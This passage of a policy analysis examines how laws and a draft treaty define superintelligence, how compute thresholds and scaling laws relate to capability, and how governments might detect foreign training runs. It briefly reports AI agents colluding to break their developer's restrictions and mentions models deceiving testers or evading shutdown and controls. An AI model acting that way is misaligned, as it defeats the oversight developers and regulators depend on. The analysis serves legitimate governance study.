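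Dropping "match" improves the definition, because a system that only equals people no longer qualifies. "Most" is also clearer than "a broad range", which could mean a third of all tasks. But the definition doesn't specify which humans a system must beat, and any margin seems to be enough. Astra arguably beats a typical adult at most cognitive tasks but probably doesn't beat leading specialists at most of them. Bostrom's definition has the same gap, but no one can be sent to prison under it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a developer facing prosecution would certainly make this argument.

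Two other provisions might matter more in practice, because officials could enforce them without deciding whether any system was superintelligent. The first would immediately pause development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The second would then require companies that build or sell advanced AI to have a charter from the department, according to Stan.

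The other is a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for all of them, so this part of the bill is easier to apply than the definition of superintelligence. It also covers many more systems. If the statutory wording is as broad as this description, the ban would apply to any chatbot that can deceive a human by bluffing in a card game.

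*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. It has a point, because the sponsors' press release cites OpenAI agents that found each other on a shared message board and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and says that AI has recently been used to create new viruses.

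Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has spoken warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. That does not address Reason's complaint, which concerns the most capable systems now in use. Sanders and Casar might accept that some of those would become illegal, since they announced the bill on the grounds that companies were already losing control of their models. Banning existing products because they can deceive people may be justified, but calling the bill a ban on superintelligence would still hide that it covers dangerous AI in general.

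Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fears and praised them for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Several employees of leading AI companies did endorse it, but the statements Cappelletti quotes from them are about the danger of superintelligence and don't explain how an official would recognise it.

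### The draft treaty's definition

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty.

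The introduction uses a conventional definition of superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But the treaty itself defines it as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

This definition has a clear advantage over counting tasks because it names the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. Nobody has to decide how many weak spots a system can have and still count as superintelligence. Osprey's trouble with cluttered diagrams would matter only if it made Osprey less able to destroy humanity.

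The disadvantage is that nobody can run the test. In sealed environments, evaluators can test parts of the ability, such as breaking into computers, designing pathogens, or avoiding shutdown. But a model could do well on every part and still fail to combine them over months against people trying to stop it. The answer also depends on factors outside the model, such as how good the defences are and how many copies are running. The same weights might meet the definition one year and fail it the next if governments had stockpiled a better vaccine.

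No public evidence shows that any model available in late 2026 could destroy or disempower humanity. That none has done so is only weak evidence that none could, since a system could have that ability and never use it. The second half of the Sanders-Casar definition has the same problem, and it would be worse there because a prosecutor would have to prove the ability beyond reasonable doubt.

### Presuming the aim

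Under the draft treaty, if a project breaks the training limits without authorisation from the coalition's technical body, the parties must assume that it has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article I forbids the parties to seek superintelligence as well as to build it, so such a project is a serious breach as soon as it breaks the limits, whatever the resulting model can do.

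The limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses, are as follows.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run | Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
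| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same possibility of an exception |
| Group of connected AI chips | More than 16 Nvidia H100s or equivalent | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

The chip limit supports the other limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model in secret, but would take years to break the main limit.

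Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and because operations are fairly easy to define and count. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent.

They also wanted to cover accidents. The international protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it doesn't cover a device that does so unintentionally. A treaty that banned only deliberate attempts at superintelligence would likewise not cover a developer who created it by accident.

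Defining a breach by computation and permission would help enforcement considerably. A government accusing another would have to show how much computation the project used and that it had no permission. Both are questions of fact, though finding the answers in a foreign country may be very difficult. The accuser would not have to prove what the developers intended or persuade allies that an unfinished model would become superintelligent.

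But the presumption will often be false. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, used about three times the permitted amount. It isn't superintelligent on any sensible reading of the definitions above. Yet if a company trained an identical model without permission while the treaty was in force, the other parties would have to treat it as an attempt at superintelligence.

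The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe, including some above the main limit. Harmless projects therefore mostly need to ask permission, but this is still a heavy burden. Suppose a group of American hospitals wants to train a model on patient scans using 10^23 operations. Unless the technical body has already made an exception for such work, the hospitals must give the body's staff supervised access to the code and the scans, and an inspector representing China could refuse to let the training start.

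Some legal presumptions can be rebutted. Singapore's drug law presumes that anyone carrying more than two grams of pure heroin is trafficking, but it lets the accused prove otherwise. The treaty's definition gives a developer no similar chance to show that a run had another purpose, although a separate article commits the parties to a process for settling disputes. Letting developers rebut the presumption would protect those who make honest mistakes, but it would also bring back the argument about intent that the clause was written to avoid.

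The treaty already bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and a government could enforce that ban without considering a run's purpose. The presumption mainly makes a breach more serious. A country that exceeds a technical limit might expect a complaint, while one presumed to be building something that could kill everyone might expect sanctions or sabotage. This could strengthen deterrence, but it would also give a hostile government an excuse to attack a rival's harmless project.

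Dangerous work could also stay below the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, two years from now a run at the legal maximum would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. They propose restricting research into better training methods and letting the technical body's director-general lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the change needs approval from the United States and China. Regulators could therefore apply the limits without judging whether a run amounts to superintelligence, but somebody must keep deciding how much training is still safe.

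Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction can reasonably accept these drawbacks, as Scher and colleagues do. To someone who thinks the danger is small or distant, a great deal of useful research would need foreign approval for little benefit. The presumption lets both agree on whether a project has broken the rules, which the definition alone could not do.

### A bill with other triggers

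The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would instead create a "risk-based framework" for developing and deploying frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's favourable analysis, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

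The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws. The draft's key terms include "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". A frontier developer must have gross revenue above $50 million, and an incident can qualify before anyone is harmed. Unlike the state laws, the draft doesn't count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as an incident. By contrast, Sanders and Casar treat the mere capacity to deceive as grounds for a ban.

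Such rules would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because a regulator can test whether a model helps people make weapons. But a regulator that looks only for named dangers could miss a system that is extraordinarily capable in ways nobody thought to list.

Some people in AI policy are starting to use the word much more loosely. Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (November 2026) that the Foundation for American Innovation was renaming its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond uses the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions". The best current agents arguably do that already. If Congress wrote something similar into the federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and also passed the Sanders-Casar ban on "artificial superintelligence", agencies would have to promote "Super Intelligence"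 while prosecuting people for building "artificial superintelligence".

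## What does the size of a training run reveal?

The Hawley-Blumenthal programme, the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill and the limits in the draft treaty depend on how many operations a developer uses in training. Officials can work out that number before a run starts, when there is no model to test, but it is harder to know what they can conclude from it.

### Counting the operations

Analysts estimate training compute either from the model or from the chips. The estimate from the model is:

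training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to get the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

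Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those parameters go into the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

The estimate from the chips is:

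training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. At 40% utilisation, they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 25% utilisation, they would reach only about 6 × 10^25 in the same time. An outside observer might know the dates of the run and the number of chips but would have to guess the utilisation.

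Epoch AI, a research non-profit with a large public database of AI models, uses both methods and prefers the first when it has the details, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. It also grades its estimates by confidence. Nine times out of ten, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

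These margins matter near a threshold. Suppose a developer disclosed that it had used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. Epoch would rate an estimate based on that disclosure "confident". At 40% utilisation, the run comes to about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but could be above or below the 10^26 threshold common in American bills. An intelligence service might have only a leak or the size of a data centre to work from, and Epoch would rate an estimate based on either "likely".

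When Epoch has few technical details about a model, it sometimes infers the model's compute from benchmark scores. This is reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but it would be circular for an assessor to use the resulting figure as evidence of the model's ability.

A regulator with the training logs could measure a run's size much more precisely, but so far regulators have relied on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check those reports or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all the relevant runs.

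### What a threshold claims

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, among other duties, but it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

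In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law and several federal bills use the same threshold. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

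Models are not known to gain any new ability at either threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found that Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported training compute above 10^25 operations, though a few others, including GPT-4, had probably exceeded that figure too. The American threshold was still some way above the compute used to train the largest models of the time.

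The largest training runs now far exceed both thresholds. Epoch's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Our World in Data. That is 94 times the EU threshold and more than nine times the American one. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google built the seven largest models with known compute figures. Any count of models above either threshold is a minimum, because about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch considers notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

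Under most of these laws, crossing a threshold means only that a model deserves a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is a rough guide to how much harm it might cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. One alternative it mentions is training cost, for which a vetoed California bill set a threshold of $100 million.

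The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a biology model that took only 10^24 operations to train. Nobody thinks ESM3 is superintelligent, but a regulator that looked only at compute would have ignored it.

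### What scaling laws can forecast

A larger run generally produces a better model, and researchers have formulas, called scaling laws, for how much better. What these formulas forecast is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A DeepMind team published a well-known version in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

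For the model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.80. Ten times as much compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, would lower the loss to 1.77. That means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 16.5% to 17.1%. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula's constants vary between datasets and both runs are far larger than those the team studied.

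Engineers can use such formulas to plan a run and notice early if something has gone wrong. But the formulas don't show whether the second model could design a computer chip or deceive its testers.

Broad ability is somewhat easier to forecast than particular skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then examines three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same training methods within each family, so differences in size should explain most of the differences in ability. On average, ten times as much compute raised a model's score on the scale by about 0.39 points.

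For comparison, GPT-5 scored 1.05 points above GPT-4. At that average rate, closing the gap through compute alone would take about 500 times as much compute. At the rates for the individual Llama families, it would take from about 200 to 6,000 times as much. An assessor who knew exactly how much larger a new run was would therefore still have only a vague idea of how much better the model would be.

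Scores on a particular test can also jump while broad ability rises steadily. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score this way:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a test with a slope of 5, a model whose ability is 0.8 points below the test's difficulty scores about 2%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 points of ability, a model trained with ten times the compute scores 11%, and one trained with a hundred times the compute scores 47%. Somebody who had seen only the first two results could easily underestimate the third. In principle the formula would help, but it requires knowing the test's difficulty, which Ho and colleagues found hard to estimate for tests that few models do well on. For tests of superintelligence, there would be no successful models to calibrate against.

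Models of similar overall ability also have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known model, scored 166 on Epoch's general index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. In November another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, took the overall record with 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). No Anthropic model is among the seven largest with known figures, but the company may not have disclosed enough for an estimate.

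An assessor visiting halfway through pre-training would forecast better than one working from the plan. The rest of the run would only double the compute, which adds about 0.12 points if the Llama average applies within a run. With access to the checkpoints, the assessor could probably forecast the model's broad ability at the end of pre-training fairly well. The effect of post-training is harder to predict. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

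### A fixed threshold after two years

As developers find more efficient ways to train, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, but their range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on an earlier study. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses threefold for pre-training and adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that better post-training contributes another factor of three.

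Suppose Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 operations today and does not change it. The table shows how much compute would produce the same ability two years from now, and how many of today's chips could supply that compute in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

| Improvement each year | Operations needed in two years | Chips needed for 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25,000 |
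| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 9-fold (3-fold each from pre-training and post-training) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

At the threefold rate, a company could match the ability of today's 10^26 model with a training run almost ten times smaller than the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists improvements in algorithms among the core difficulties in checking whether countries are keeping to an AI agreement.

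The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If Astra's successors keep to that pace, the largest run in two years will use about 1.7 × 10^28 operations, 170 times the threshold. The law would then cover many models far from the frontier and miss some as capable as models it covered in 2026.

Congress could raise the threshold to follow the frontier, or lower it to keep matching the same level of ability. Since superintelligence is an absolute standard, a threshold meant to catch it should come down over time. It would then cover more and more small developers, who would reasonably object that their models were no better than those already in common use.

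The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new method saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If most improvements work like this, someone with a small cluster gets much less than the headline rate, and compute remains informative for longer.

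*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by contrast, models diminishing returns to scale. If each further increase in scale adds less, the advantage of very large models shrinks, and almost anyone may eventually have access to frontier ability. The two papers are compatible, because new methods could favour large runs now even if extra scale matters less in the long term. For a regulator setting a threshold for the next two years, the evidence about past methods seems more useful than a long-term model, but it isn't strong enough to justify keeping the same threshold for a decade.

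Regular revision would require someone to notice when progress sped up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But their method produced false alarms in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration, so they recommend using it to prompt further investigation.

### Ability from outside the main run

Developers can also improve a model in ways that barely affect its compute total. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computing. If the large model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the small one takes 10^24, the Obernolte-Trahan definition covers the large model but apparently not the small one, because it counts only the computing for the model in question.

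Reinforcement learning after pre-training can also make a model more capable, as DeepSeek's R1 showed in 2025, but the computing it uses is harder to count. The model first has to generate many attempts at each task. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it, so a developer that discards most of the attempts might use more computing to generate them than to train on the rest. The Obernolte-Trahan draft includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether discarded attempts count, so a developer near the threshold would have a reason to leave them out to stay below it.

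The training total doesn't include inference compute. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order mentions it. In Ansari's example, an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. That hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, and repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers, as with programs and formal proofs. Both are important parts of AI research, so repeated attempts could help with much of what a government would worry about.

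Inference is getting cheaper too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. The cost of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls less than fivefold a year.

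A fall in the cost of using a model doesn't reduce the training a developer needs, but it lets an owner afford more copies. If a team of AI agents costs $1 million a day today, a 13-fold annual fall would bring that to about $6,000 a day in two years.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. After adjusting for quality, Zhu estimates that prices roughly halved each year, which would leave the agents costing about $230,000 a day. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens, and on that basis the agents would still cost around $1 million a day. Roodman and Bye's figure fits an owner who wants a fixed standard of work and always switches to the cheapest model that meets it. Zhu's per-task figure is closer to what customers have been paying as they moved to models that reason for longer. An assessor estimating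 how large an AI workforce a company could run in 2028 would have to consider both.

Counting chips can also understate the size of that workforce. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### The run, the model and the system

The EU threshold and the Obernolte-Trahan draft already add up the training that goes into a model instead of counting each run separately. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the law by dividing a long run into several short ones. Epoch's figures also add up the training for each model.

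Adding up the runs still leaves out combinations of models. Suppose a company trains ten specialist models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, then connects them with software that sends each task to the most suitable one. No model crosses the American threshold, although the system took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Tools cause a similar problem, since a model that can search a company's files, run experiments and keep notes for months is more capable than the same model answering questions in a chat window.

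The number of copies a company runs also matters. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch report's upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. A company might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, which sets the threshold at a large group of experts, by buying more chips to run a model it had finished training months earlier. Because this would involve no new training run, a regulator waiting for one would have nothing to inspect.

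Training runs are still useful for deciding when to inspect, because a run has a start date, occupies a large number of chips, and can be stopped by an official order. To judge whether the developer has superintelligence, however, an assessor should ask what it could do over the next few months with all its models, tools and chips together. This question is vaguer, and its answer changes whenever the company expands, but it is closer to what a government fears. It may also suit an intelligence service better, because estimating how many chips a foreign company owns is probably easier than establishing what it ran on them, provided the company has no hidden data centres.

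### Compute as a first filter

People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. They argue that a government can't examine every AI model, so it needs a simple way to decide where to start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so rules based on compute affect almost no one else. Compute also provides evidence before the model exists, when there is nothing to test. And a developer can't easily fake the need for tens of thousands of expensive chips.

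This argument is good as long as the threshold stays near the frontier. If the threshold were fixed at 10^26, it would affect more companies every year, and under a rule that counts cumulative compute, every update to a covered model would start above the threshold. Ansari is more critical of the current thresholds but still considers them necessary for picking out models to examine more closely.

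Today, the filter would probably catch the first superintelligent system, which will most likely come from a developer with an enormous computing budget and would almost certainly take more than 10^26 operations to train. But ordinary leading models also exceed that threshold. If 40 models crossed it in a year and at most one was superintelligent, the chance that any given one of them was superintelligent would be no more than one in 40. A government would need far better evidence to order a company to shut down.

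A low figure is more useful than a high one. If a project has only ever had enough chips for 10^23 operations, it is very unlikely to have trained a superintelligent model from scratch, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. An intelligence service could use that to rule out most of the world's AI projects and concentrate on the few that remain. It would first need to check that the project hadn't obtained a stronger model's weights or outputs. It would also need to repeat the assessment regularly, because if training becomes three times as efficient each year, a project that was ten times too small in 2026 could be large enough by early 2029 without buying more chips.

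## Can one government see another country's training runs?

An intelligence service can't read a foreign developer's training logs, so it has to assess a training run from outside. It has to find the data centre, estimate its computing power, work out whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, identify the model, and judge how capable it will be. Each step depends on the one before, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

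### Finding the data centre

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how to identify them in images that show details half a metre across. The main hall is a very large building, often with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look the same, but a data hall has a substation, rows of backup generators and banks of cooling equipment around it instead of trucks and loading bays.

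Images can also expose false claims. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from earlier that month shows that the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, though xAI had permission for only 15. In both cases, people already knew where to look. The federation considers satellite images badly suited to finding unknown sites or following what a data centre does once it is finished.

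Small sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what an observer could see at sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power).

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building this small |
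| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. That figure comes from a single image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden data centres with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one that large would be difficult to conceal.

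### Counting the chips

Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, then estimate the number of chips from its power. For Colossus, Epoch AI's method gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. An H100 needs about 1.6 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling, according to figures in Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Colossus could therefore hold about 125,000 to 310,000 H100s. Its actual capacity is about 200,000 chips.

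That is a reasonable result, but the analysts knew roughly which chips were inside. Some newer chips do the same work with about 40% less electricity, so someone who didn't know the type would have to raise the upper estimate to about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The highest estimate would then be more than four times the lowest, even though this is one of the best-documented data centres in the world. Estimates for other sites can rest on very informal evidence. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that 110,000 chips were operating, based on turbines that looked connected and Musk's earlier tweets.

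Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the remaining owners and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit offers little reassurance, since a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

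Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, especially for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of what investigators missed. The range is more than fivefold even though the United States controls the export of these chips and can prosecute the smugglers.

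A foreign developer's chips may not be in its own country either. Chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, surged in the year to June 2026, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) reports that nobody knows exactly how many chips Chinese firms bought through a gap in the export rules. Developers can also rent chips abroad, so an American intelligence service could study every data centre in China and still miss a Chinese training run in Virginia. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI, but that rule is now effectively dead, according to Lawfare.

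### Training a model or running one

Training and inference draw electricity differently. Training keeps thousands of chips working in step for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares it to a large industrial plant that runs steadily near full power, except for sudden interruptions when many chips go idle together. The site's power can then fall towards 20–25% of its maximum within seconds and recover just as quickly. Power use during inference varies more randomly because it depends on users' requests. A study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that an operator could safely connect about 21% more equipment to the same power supply for inference but only about 3% more for training, because chips used for training reach peak power at the same time.

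Each training step also produces a small rise and fall in power use, which gives a run a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for following that rhythm as it drifts, using a meter outside the chips. The method has to cope with other equipment that produces similar patterns and with operators who pay to disguise them. The test data came from a mathematical model of a data centre, so the method still needs trials at real ones. Parshall is optimistic that analysts could detect signs of training further away, in the local electricity network.

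Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. They think it would probably be hard to identify training from power use if a government were trying to hide it. Temporary access to the developer's code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of known workloads on the same machines. But an intelligence service is unlikely to have that access, or even a power meter. Satellites can't measure power second by second, so the service would need the local utility's cooperation or a way to spy on the utility.

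The distinction between training and inference is becoming less useful. A data centre doing only the inference for reinforcement learning might look as though it were serving customers. A data centre running a hundred thousand copies of a finished model to do AI research might look the same, and that could be the project a rival government most wants to find.

### Identifying the model and judging its ability

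Neither the building nor its power use would show whether a run was producing a chatbot, a weather model or a superhuman AI researcher. To find out, an outside observer needs documents, a copy of the model or someone who knows.

Publishing a model's weights solves most of the problem, because foreign testers can then download the model and examine it as thoroughly as a domestic regulator could. A technical paper may also give the model's size and the amount of training data. DeepSeek published both figures for V3, so outsiders can easily estimate its training compute. Researchers still dispute whether DeepSeek reported its headline training cost accurately, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). But a published model is only evidence of what the developer could do some months ago, and the developer may already be running a better one that it hasn't published.

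Without a copy of the model, analysts can estimate its capabilities by extrapolating from the developer's resources. *Safety Features* reports that later analysis suggested a simple extrapolation of scaling laws could have predicted the performance of the DeepSeek model whose 2025 release shocked the stock market. Extrapolation would work much less well for a developer that had discovered or stolen a better training method. A RAND report on protecting such methods warns that theft or leaks could compress years of AI progress. Two countries with identical data centres could therefore be years apart in AI capabilities without satellite images showing any difference.

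Official documents can reveal some of what another government is doing with AI. Analysts at the Emerging Technology Observatory examined thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They found that the military buys advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American chips or distilled from American models. This is useful evidence about what the military is using, but a secret project to build superintelligence would be unlikely to publish its procurement requests.

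Intercepted messages could reveal a run's purpose, test results or schedule. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how often interception would succeed, because it depends on signals that a careful developer could suppress. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. The CIA has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits this case well, because a researcher who has seen the latest test results could explain what satellite images can't show. However, that researcher might be exaggerating, working for the other side, or familiar with only one part of the project.

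### What inspectors could add

Governments that agreed to inspections could avoid much of this guesswork. Scher and Thiergart examine how such governments might locate AI chips, confirm that known data centres aren't carrying out a forbidden training run, and confirm that evaluation results come from the right model.

To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately if the host country let them in. Chips could also prove their approximate location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but existing chips would need better protection against tampering. With either method, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for secret data centres, because they expect such a search to be difficult. Chips in separate places can also increasingly train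 one model together. A large run might combine sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites too.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In one approach, called compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, partly by repeating samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

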